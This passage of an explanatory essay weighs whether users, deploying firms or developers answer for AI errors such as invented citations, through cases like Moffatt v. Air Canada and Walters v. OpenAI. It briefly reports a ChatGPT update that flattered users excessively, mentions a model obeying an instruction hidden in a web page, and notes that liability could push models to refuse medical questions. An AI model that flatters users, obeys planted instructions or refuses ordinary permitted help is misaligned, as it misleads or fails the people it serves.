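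Mathematicians argued about this rule in 2026. The AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* records that the American Mathematical Society's publications committee had adopted COPE's statement. But Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

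The two companies' practices differ more than they may seem to. A company can correct a paper, answer questions about it and pay damages, so OpenAI's signature addresses COPE's worry about responsibility, though not the mathematicians' worry about credit. Claude can do none of those things on its own account. A computer can check the steps in a proof, so one could argue that mathematics needs accountable authors less than medicine does. But readers may still want someone to ask whether the paper acknowledges the earlier work it relies on, or whether the theorem in the computer file is the one in the title.

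Under the publishing rules, only a human can be accountable, so a person who contributed very little must still sign the paper. Awkwardly, signing normally earns them credit as well as making them accountable.

### Credit and blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that a person can deserve full blame for bad work they produce with a language model, but little credit for good work produced the same way.

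The reason is that credit and blame have different requirements. A person can deserve blame for a harm just by being reckless or negligent, which takes no effort. To deserve credit for something good, they must have put in effort, shown talent or made a sacrifice. Someone who uses a language model can avoid the effort and still be careless. If the consultant typed one request and forwarded the result, they would deserve little credit for a sound report but would still be at fault for a false citation. The same is true outside AI, where a house guest who leaves the gate open is to blame when the dog escapes but earns no praise for closing it on other days.

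Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect the asymmetry to produce "achievement gaps", in which AI-assisted work benefits people but no human can claim it as an achievement. Professionals who used to write might instead supervise software, which would give them fewer chances to excel but just as many to fail. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also give institutions the job of training people who use language models, and developers the job of warning about inaccurate output. They disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to brainstorm for their own article.

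Several of the same researchers then tested whether the public shares this view. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each participant read one version of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post by hand, with an ordinary language model, or with a "personalised" model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

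The table shows how the average ratings differed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

| Comparison | Britain | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: ordinary model, compared with no AI | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | – |
| Credit: personalised model, compared with ordinary | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
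| Blame: ordinary model, compared with no AI | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | – |
| Blame: personalised model, compared with ordinary | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

Singapore has no figures for writing without AI because a programming error spoiled that part of the survey. The Chinese result for blame in the last row was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with and attitudes toward AI.

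Robin received less credit for using an ordinary model in all three countries with usable data, but using it did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them. One American participant summed up the reasoning about blame: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Both results fit the theory well. The personalised model restored most of the credit, apparently because people saw Robin's earlier effort in the result. In Britain, using AI increased the blame, which the theory had not predicted.

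Participants everywhere also gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. Earp and colleagues are cautious about this result, since a blame score of 60 may not mean the same as a credit score of 60. The comparisons within each scale are more reliable. The experiment also leaves out most of what makes office work difficult. Robin has no employer, manager or deadline, and could have read the post properly before publishing it, so the experiment supports the asymmetry for people who are free to take care and don't. Agreement among participants also doesn't show that their moral view is correct.

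Under the theory, the asymmetry has more to do with low effort than with AI. A consultant who spends two days testing every claim in an AI draft deserves credit for the result because it took effort and skill. But nobody can see the errors that careful checking removed. If managers assume that AI-assisted work was easy, they will give the careful consultant as little credit as the careless one. Earp and colleagues note that full blame with reduced credit could discourage people from using AI or from admitting that they use it. Hidden use would worsen the problems described in the previous section, because a manager who does not know that AI wrote a draft has less reason to check its citations.

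Whether users are to blame depends on whether they were negligent, and how much care is reasonable depends on the time, information and authority they had. The main objection to holding users responsible builds on this point.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly protect the technology. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the blame for a system's failure, so that the system itself still seems sound.

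One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a valve that had opened to relieve the pressure jammed open and let cooling water drain out. A backup supply could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

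Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse. But the control room's designers had left out information the operators needed. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish observes that "human error" usually refers to operators' errors, not designers'.

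The office counterpart is a consultant who gets one day to write a report that used to take a week. The AI tool formats its references neatly but doesn't show which ones it has looked up. The draft has 150 citations, and spending five minutes on each source would take twelve and a half hours. The consultant checks the twenty that look most important, but the false one is among the other 130. When the department complains, the firm accurately announces that an employee did not follow the review process, but it doesn't mention the deadline, the tool or the person who chose both.

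Step two of the argument is much weaker in this version of the case, because the consultant could have checked any one of the citations but not all of them. "Able to check" can mean either, and people who blame the user tend to rely on the first meaning, although full blame would require that the user could have checked every citation. The evidence on how well people catch AI errors, even when they have time, is not encouraging. Specialised tools may not solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research products connected to real databases still made things up 17% to 33% of the time.

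Professional rules can make a crumple zone more likely. Elish quotes a US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. The ABA's opinion and COPE's statement also assign responsibility in advance. This helps readers and clients, who need someone to ask, but it doesn't give the responsible person any more control.

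The objection has limits, though. The operators at Three Mile Island faced alarms, misleading instruments and an overheating reactor, while the lawyers in *Mata* had a short list of cases to look up and a judge asking them to do so. Elish also accepts that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. The user has a weaker defence when a citation is false, because a reader can discover the error in minutes, the user's name is on the document, and everyone knows that the user could have looked it up.

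### Whether users can refuse

Defenders of the argument reply to Elish that professionals may refuse to use AI, or use it only for as much work as they can check. The consultant could have written a shorter report with thirty citations, or told the partner that one day was not enough. They can be at fault for the earlier choice to accept the deadline and rely on the tool, even if thorough checking was impossible by the afternoon. Professional independence exists partly to allow such refusals. Clients and courts trust lawyers because a lawyer is supposed to turn down an instruction that would mean filing something unreliable.

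This reply works well for people who choose their own tools and deadlines, such as a partner in a law firm or a professor writing a paper, but less well for a junior consultant who could lose their job. Like Aristotle's sailors throwing the cargo overboard, the consultant makes a choice, but most people would blame them less than they would blame someone under no pressure. When an employer requires staff to use AI and sets targets that assume they will, most of the choice in step one belongs to the employer.

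Refusing also becomes harder as AI becomes normal. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at law firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. In Opinion 512, the ABA surprised the law firm Foley by speculating that lawyers might one day have to use generative AI. If that happens, a lawyer who refuses could fall below the standard of competence, and the profession could no longer defend its rule by arguing that using the tool is optional.

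Refusing to use AI is also not a practical option for everyone. The manager who signed the report may not have known that AI wrote any of it. Self-represented litigants could do without the chatbot, but many would then have no help at all.

A user who cannot refuse can often still be honest about what they have done. The junior consultant could have sent the draft with a note saying "I have checked twenty of the 150 sources." The citation would still have been false, but the consultant would not have vouched for the other 130 sources, so step three of the argument would no longer apply. If the manager then signed the report without having anyone check those sources, or deleted the note before the department could see it, most of the blame would move to the manager.

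## The case for holding the deploying organisation responsible

The manager in the running case may have had no more choice than the consultant. Someone more senior at the consulting firm bought the AI tool, decided a report should take a day instead of a week, and agreed the fee with the department. On this view, the firm should answer for the false citation, whatever its staff did wrong.

### The argument

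The firm had more control than anyone who worked on the report. The consultant could have checked a few more citations, but the firm could have bought a tool that looks up references, or allowed two more days. The firm was also better placed to know the risk. A consultant who finds one invented citation may think it was a fluke, but a firm that writes 300 reports a year and logs the errors knows roughly how often it happens.

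The firm also takes the profit. If the tool saves four days' work on each report, it seems unfair for the claimant to bear the cost of the resulting errors. Holding the firm liable also gives it a financial reason to check citations. Suppose that checking every citation costs the firm £1,000 per report, and that skipping the check causes £3,000 of harm on average. If the firm expects to pay for only £500 of that harm, it saves money by skipping the check. If it has to pay the full £3,000, checking is cheaper. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which in this example is the firm.

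*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs say the company knew that a tool called nH Predict had a 90% error rate, and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. The tool does not appear to be generative AI, but a company that gains from errors would have the same incentive to keep using faulty software of any kind.

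The firm can also insure itself and raise its fees slightly, which spreads a loss that could ruin a single consultant or claimant. This works only if insurers will cover AI errors, and some have started to exclude them.

The firm's control and knowledge are reasons to blame it, while its profit and insurance are only reasons to make it pay compensation. If a firm allowed plenty of time for checking and a careless consultant skipped it, the firm might deserve little blame but still be the right party to compensate the claimant.

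### Liability for employees

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. This doctrine is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The claimant must prove that the worker was an employee and not an independent contractor, that the worker committed a legal wrong such as negligence, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. An English judge explained the last requirement in 1834 by saying that a master is not liable for a servant who is on "a frolic of his own".

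The consultant in the running case is an employee who did the firm's work carelessly, so a court can apply the doctrine without deciding what an AI system is. The claimant would still have to show that the consultant owed them a duty of care. The doctrine is harder to apply when no employee did anything wrong, for example when an AI system answered a customer and nobody read the answer. Some legal scholars would treat the system like an employee, so that the company would automatically be liable for its mistakes.

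The analogy with an employer is appealing because the company gives the system its tasks, profits from its work and can stop using it. But vicarious liability makes an employer pay for someone else's wrong, and an AI system cannot commit a wrong because it owes no legal duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. This test works well for a false citation, but less well for mistakes no human would make, such as following an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page's code.

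Employees can also explain themselves, and the risk of losing their jobs gives them a reason to be careful. An AI system "can't be hired or fired", as Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026), so some human has to be responsible for the process. This strengthens the case against the company, since the threat of a penalty could influence no one else in the exchange.

The biggest difficulty with the employee analogy is that an employer can train its staff, whereas a language model's developer has already determined most of its habits. In that respect the model is more like a worker on loan from another business. In one case, a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a company that loaded ships, and the driver negligently injured someone. In 1946 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the harbour authority liable because the company could tell the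 driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. A deployer can likewise tell a model what to write but has little say in how it does so. The analogy could therefore support suing the developer.

Unlike the loading company, the deployer can read a report before sending it out. If it lets a system answer customers directly, it has chosen to give up that control.

It seems simpler to treat AI as equipment and ask whether the company used it carefully. Companies generally owe a duty of reasonable care to workers, site visitors and sometimes the public, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains in advice on using AI for workplace safety. Some statutes, including the EU's AI Act, add specific duties for deployers. But claimants then have to prove the company was careless, which they would not have to do under *respondeat superior*.

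### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal took the simpler approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that said so.

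Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been odd even if a person had given the information, since companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers.

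In February 2024 the tribunal held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

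Air Canada's chatbot was probably not generative. Moffatt used it 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Most customer service chatbots of the time chose from answers that staff had prepared. If this one did too, someone at the airline had written or approved the misleading sentence and could have corrected it.

Nobody writes a generative chatbot's sentences in advance, so an airline that used one could argue that it had tested the system thoroughly and could not have foreseen the error. The decision leaves room for this defence because it was based on the airline's failure to take reasonable care. But the defence looks weak for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, since any company that installs one should know that language models sometimes invent policies. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind courts.

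### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte admitted failures in reviewing its report for the Australian government. It answered to its client for them as a firm, without a tribunal ruling, and repaid the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000.

The department hosted the AI tool, so one could ask whether it should have shared the cost as a deployer. The most important failure was that the consultants didn't look up their references. Hosting gave the department some control over which tool they used, but none over whether they did this. When there are two deployers, it makes sense to ask which of them could have arranged the missing check.

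Air Canada paid Moffatt roughly what the chatbot's mistake had cost him, but Deloitte's refund was part of the price of the report, unrelated to any harm the report might do to other people. Refunds alone therefore give firms too little reason to pay for checking. Bad publicity adds to the incentive, but in Deloitte's case it depended on one academic happening to spot the errors.

### What managers and workers think

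Workers tend to blame the organisation when it uses an AI-written document that nobody has reviewed. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, ran the survey. Each respondent considered a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The scenario had three versions: a person wrote the procedure, an AI drafted it and someone reviewed it, or an AI drafted it and nobody reviewed it.

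When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. In total, 56% blamed leadership or the safety department, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups were about the same size, the 17-point difference between reviewed and unreviewed drafts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point difference between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could be. The missing review seems to have mattered more to people than the use of AI.

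The combined figure overstates the survey's support for blaming those in charge. A safety department is part of the organisation, but its staff may have as little say over deadlines as the consultant does.

The survey also suggests that leaders do not know how much checking happens. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted documents, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Frontline workers may not see the reviews, because they are much less likely than leaders to know how their employer produces safety documents. That explanation is less convincing for safety professionals, who would presumably do much of the reviewing. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content.

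Managers say it is unclear who should be held responsible when things go wrong as companies give AI systems more autonomy, according to Bloomberg's *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, October 2026). The article reports on a study by Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the research firm GBK Collective. The study's sample was 1,416 leaders and employees of large US companies, according to its press release, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026). While 67% said they used AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, only 17% let agents act autonomously. Much of the uncertainty may therefore concern work in which a human still takes part.

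The same study found that 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees agreed. An employer who wrongly believes that staff know how to check AI output will tend to blame a mistake on the employee's carelessness.

The Conference Board, a business research group, found similar uncertainty in a survey of 775 leaders in several countries. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, reports that 37% said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear. The leaders also had to review more AI-generated work.

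### Firms that pass responsibility down

One objection is that holding the organisation responsible changes little, because the organisation will pass the responsibility on to its staff. In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees around the world, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). The TRADESAFE respondents said whom they would blame in an imagined case, while IBM's described their own experience, so the two results are compatible. Many employees seem to be blamed for failures that other workers would blame on someone more senior.

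The employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe told Canadian HR Reporter that employers should treat AI like any other work tool. An employer that has trained its staff and told them to check AI output may discipline someone who pastes an invented claim into a client message. An employee who followed the policy and double-checked the information but still missed the mistake is in a different position. Lapointe says employers need to put the training and rules in place first.

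This standard is sensible, but it doesn't account for time. If a firm trains the consultant and requires a check of every source, but allows only one day for a report with 150 citations, the consultant will break the policy however hard they work. The policy should therefore meet Porter and colleagues' requirement that a task be achievable before anyone holds the employee to the policy.

An internal policy does not legally prevent an outsider from suing the firm. The firm might then try to recover any damages from the employee. In a 1957 British case, a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then successfully sued the son in the company's name. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims except for collusion or wilful misconduct. An employer today is more likely to hold an employee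 responsible by warning or dismissing them than by seeking repayment.

Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, recommends that a named person sign off each safety document and answer for it. This would give outsiders someone to ask, but SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that it could also turn that person into a moral crumple zone. The named person needs the authority to delay a document, and the firm should record how long they had to review it. Morgan Lewis advises companies that well-drafted AI policies create a record they can use to show courts and insurers that they exercised informed human judgement. If that record included the time allowed for each review, it would also help claimants when the judgement had been rushed.

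Giving staff more say may also help. In IBM's survey, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI recommendations where the head of human resources shared responsibility for deciding which decisions humans should make, compared with 43% where human resources only gave advice. Companies that share this responsibility may also treat their employees better in other ways, so the arrangement itself may not explain the difference.

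### Tools nobody approved

Employers can also object that they did not deploy the tool. About two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employers have not approved, according to *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026). If the consultant had secretly used a free chatbot on a private phone, the firm would not have chosen it and could not have tested it.

An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In an English case decided in 1862, a London bus driver had pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had given its drivers printed instructions not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was doing the job it employed him to do, even if he did it in a forbidden way. Similarly, a consultant who uses a forbidden chatbot to write the firm's report is still doing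 the job the firm employs them to do.

Whether the firm is to blame depends on what it knew and what alternatives it offered. In KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), 91% of executives said their organisations had such policies. Executives who know that staff ignore a policy cannot claim surprise at the results. They are especially at fault if they ban AI and then set deadlines that nobody could meet without it. But a firm that provides a decent approved tool and enough time has done most of what it can, and a consultant who still secretly uses another chatbot deserves most of the blame. The firm might have to compensate the claimant in either case.

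### Small firms

Unlike a large consulting firm, a business with five employees cannot hire people to test an AI tool. It also has no access to the model's training data and no bargaining power over the vendor's terms. Holding it responsible for a model it cannot inspect seems to ignore the control condition.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers said most of their effort went into making AI drafts good enough to defend in front of a client, which the researchers call release work. This included checking drafts against professional standards, looking for a reliable source when the AI's reference failed, and refusing to give certain tasks to AI, none of which required knowing how the model worked.

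Regulators can ask companies to check what AI produces for them. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* explains that the agency criticised the company for failing to review the documents for accuracy and compliance. A company can review documents without inspecting the model, just as a café can check the temperature of a meat delivery without inspecting the supplier's lorry.

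Still, the work is harder for some people than for others. The businesses in Kenya and Nigeria also had to correct what Abdulhamid and colleagues call context misfit. The AI tools lacked knowledge of local institutions, handled local languages and accents badly, and produced unconvincing images of African people and places. Workers rewrote the text, added local sources or switched to another tool, and sometimes they gave up because the repairs took more effort than the tool was worth. In many of these firms, the person who used the AI also dealt with the client and the deadline, so they had nobody to pass the extra work to.

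The interviews took place between July and October 2023, and output from today's tools may need fewer corrections. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, do not claim that the firms are representative. Workers described what they did, but the interviews did not measure how many errors they caught. Still, the interviews show that small firms can take some responsibility for AI output, and that a deployer may have to spend time and money correcting weaknesses that a developer could have reduced for everyone.

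Some weaknesses do not show up in any single output. Suppose a small firm uses an AI tool to summarise job applications, and the tool describes applicants with foreign names slightly less warmly. Each summary looks reasonable, so the owner could read them all carefully and notice nothing. To find the pattern, someone would have to run hundreds of otherwise identical applications through the tool under different names. A firm that hires two people a year has neither the applications nor the expertise to do this, but the vendor and the developer could do it once for all their customers.

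## The case for holding the developer responsible

As with hidden bias, a developer can reduce invented references for all its customers at once. Some people would therefore assign responsibility in the running case to the company that trained a model to write citations without looking them up, rather than to the consultant or the consulting firm.

### What the developer knows and controls

Before releasing a model, a developer puts thousands of questions to it and counts the errors. In September 2025 OpenAI published such figures for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, answered 26% wrongly and declined to answer 52%. They gave almost the same share of correct answers, 24% and 22%.

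*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the announcement, argues that models guess because training and most standard tests reward guessing, much as a multiple-choice exam does when a blank answer scores nothing. The figures show that how often a model guesses rather than declining to answer depends partly on choices the developer makes, which nobody further down the chain can make. They are no guide to how often today's models err, because both models are now old and the questions were hard.

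The developer also shapes how far people trust the answers. Klenk argued that a chat window, a voice and an apparent memory make it natural to treat software as a colleague. The developer chooses all of these features and can change them quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, partly because the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Only OpenAI could fix the problem for everyone, and it withdrew the update within days.

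It seems unfair to design a product so that people trust it and then blame them for doing so. This complaint is stronger when the design hides something the user needs to know, as when a tool formats an invented citation exactly like a real one, than when it only makes the product pleasant to use. In the running case, the vendor shares the blame for the misleading formatting because it designed the screen the consultant was looking at.

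### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi's argument, which the previous section applied to the consulting firm, may fit the developer better. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It is wasteful to spend £10 preventing £5 of harm, or to let £10 of harm happen when £5 would have prevented it. If the law makes the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for accidents, that party has a reason to find the right balance.

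Suppose 10,000 firms write reports with the same model, and its false citations cause an average of £400 of harm per firm each year, or £4 million in total. The developer could add a step that looks up every citation, which would cost £1 million a year and prevent 80% of the harm. Each firm could instead check its own citations for £300 a year, which would prevent 90%.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
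|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £4.0m | £4.0m |
| Every firm checks everything | £3.0m | £0.4m | £3.4m |
| The developer adds the look-up | £1.0m | £0.8m | £1.8m |
| The developer adds the look-up, and firms check only the citations it could not find | £1.3m | £0.2m | £1.5m |

The firms would prevent more harm than the developer, but it would cost three times as much. The last row assumes that the shorter check costs each firm £30. In the previous section's example, the firm was the cheapest cost avoider only because nobody else could do anything to prevent the harm.

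If the developer pays for none of the harm, the look-up costs it £1 million and saves it nothing directly, but it may still add the look-up to attract customers. Charlotin thinks better models and tools explain most of the recent fall in court cases involving invented material, and developers made those improvements largely without courts ordering them to pay damages. So competition, like liability, can make developers careful, but it does less to protect people like the claimant, who never chose the product.

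The last row of the table shows a drawback of making the developer pay for everything. Firms would then have no financial reason to spend the £30.

Responsibility also depends on the type of error. If a veterinary practice uses a general-purpose model to convert drug doses for horses, it can look up the dose in two minutes. To catch dosing mistakes, the developer would have to hire vets, and then experts in thousands of other specialised uses. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that courts should ask who is best placed to compare the costs of accidents and prevention, and to act on the result. The vet is best placed to do this for the horse's dose, but the developer usually is for faults that recur across many uses, especially if it alone has the test results.

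Calabresi's argument supports giving developers the task of prevention and sometimes making them pay for the harm, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. A householder can often prevent a burglary more easily than anyone else by locking a window, yet the burglar is still to blame. To blame a developer, one also has to show that it fell short of the care it owed people. A company that knew about the look-up, knew roughly what it would prevent, and left it out to save money would be a good candidate for blame.

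### Uses nobody foresaw

A company that makes stairlifts knows what they will be used for, but a language model's developer does not, because customers may use the model to write a birthday speech, handle a tenancy dispute or ask about a horse. If blame requires knowledge, it seems wrong to blame the developer for harm from a use it never imagined. The engineer in Widder and Nafus's paper who compared his work to making pipe-making equipment reasoned similarly.

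Holding developers responsible for every use could also do harm. A company that must pay for all bad medical advice is safest if its model refuses medical questions. Some people would then miss a warning to go to hospital, and no one would sue the company for failing to give it. Calabresi's sum should include those losses, although they are hard to count.

The best reply is that a developer can foresee a type of error without foreseeing the particular use. Courts have long accepted a similar distinction. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. In 1963 the House of Lords held that he could recover damages because it was foreseeable that a child might get burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have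 predicted the explosion. In the running case, the developer could easily have predicted that its model would invent a source and that somebody would put it in a report, even though it could not have predicted that a consultant would cite a nonexistent study about this welfare service.

This reply could justify holding the developer responsible for any harm, since every harm is foreseeable if described vaguely enough, for instance as "a mistake". A sensible limit is that the description must be precise enough to suggest a precaution. A developer who foresees that the model will invent references can have the software look them up, or at least label those it has not looked up, whereas the only precaution suggested by "the model may give bad advice" is not to sell the model.

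EU lawmakers used the same idea when they banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or by selling a general one without adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A provider can therefore break it without knowing who will misuse its system, or against whom.

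Whether a company has adequately corrected misuse seems to depend partly on how it released the system. If anyone can download a model and run it privately, the developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw a bad update, so its responsibility lies mostly in what it did before the release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers keeps much more control, so it has less excuse for failing to correct misuse.

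### Terms of service

Developers' contracts place most of the responsibility on users. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use stated, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Anthropic told people in its consumer terms that year not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". OpenAI also capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months. A business that used the service under these terms agreed to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over that use.

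A firm that accepts terms like these agrees to do the checking, and it can't later claim that nobody warned it. But the terms don't make checking any easier. Someone who pastes a 200-page draft into a chatbot to save time has agreed to confirm every statement in the reply, which could take longer than doing the work unaided. Both sides know that few people will do this. The claimant in the running case never agreed to these terms, so a $100 limit between the developer and its customer has little bearing on what anyone owes the claimant.

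Engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard and use a warning only for the danger that remains. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of US law, takes a similar approach. If a manufacturer could reasonably have fitted a guard to a lawnmower, a sticker about the blade is no substitute. For a language model, the equivalent might be the citation look-up. A clear warning deserves more weight where no reasonable fix exists, because it is then the most a developer can offer.

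### What the warnings did in *Walters v. OpenAI*

A court in the US state of Georgia considered such warnings in May 2025. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after more requests it produced a summary falsely stating that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

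*One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds on which Walters lost. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also could not show recoverable damages, having admitted that the output did him no actual harm.

The warnings mattered most to the finding about the reader. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. AEI reports that ChatGPT had also given him much more specific warnings, telling him that it could not access the internet and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. A general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes applies equally to every sentence it writes, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. A warning that the software has not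 read the document in question is much more useful, and a reader who ignores it bears more of the responsibility.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The judge replied that this would "impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", since a developer would then have to pay for every error however careful it had been. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". The court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI could have prevented the mistake at a reasonable cost, which is the most important question in the argument for holding developers responsible.

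Goldman also observes that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. He adds that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if general disclaimers were always enough. The ruling does not make them enough in every case, because it depended on what one sceptical journalist knew. In the running case, the department receives the false citation in a signed report from a consulting firm and may never have seen a disclaimer, and the claimant certainly has not. The ruling also came from a trial court in Georgia and does not bind courts elsewhere.

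### Suits over injuries

People who say a chatbot contributed to a death have mostly sued over its design. The best-known early case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the app's developer and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault.

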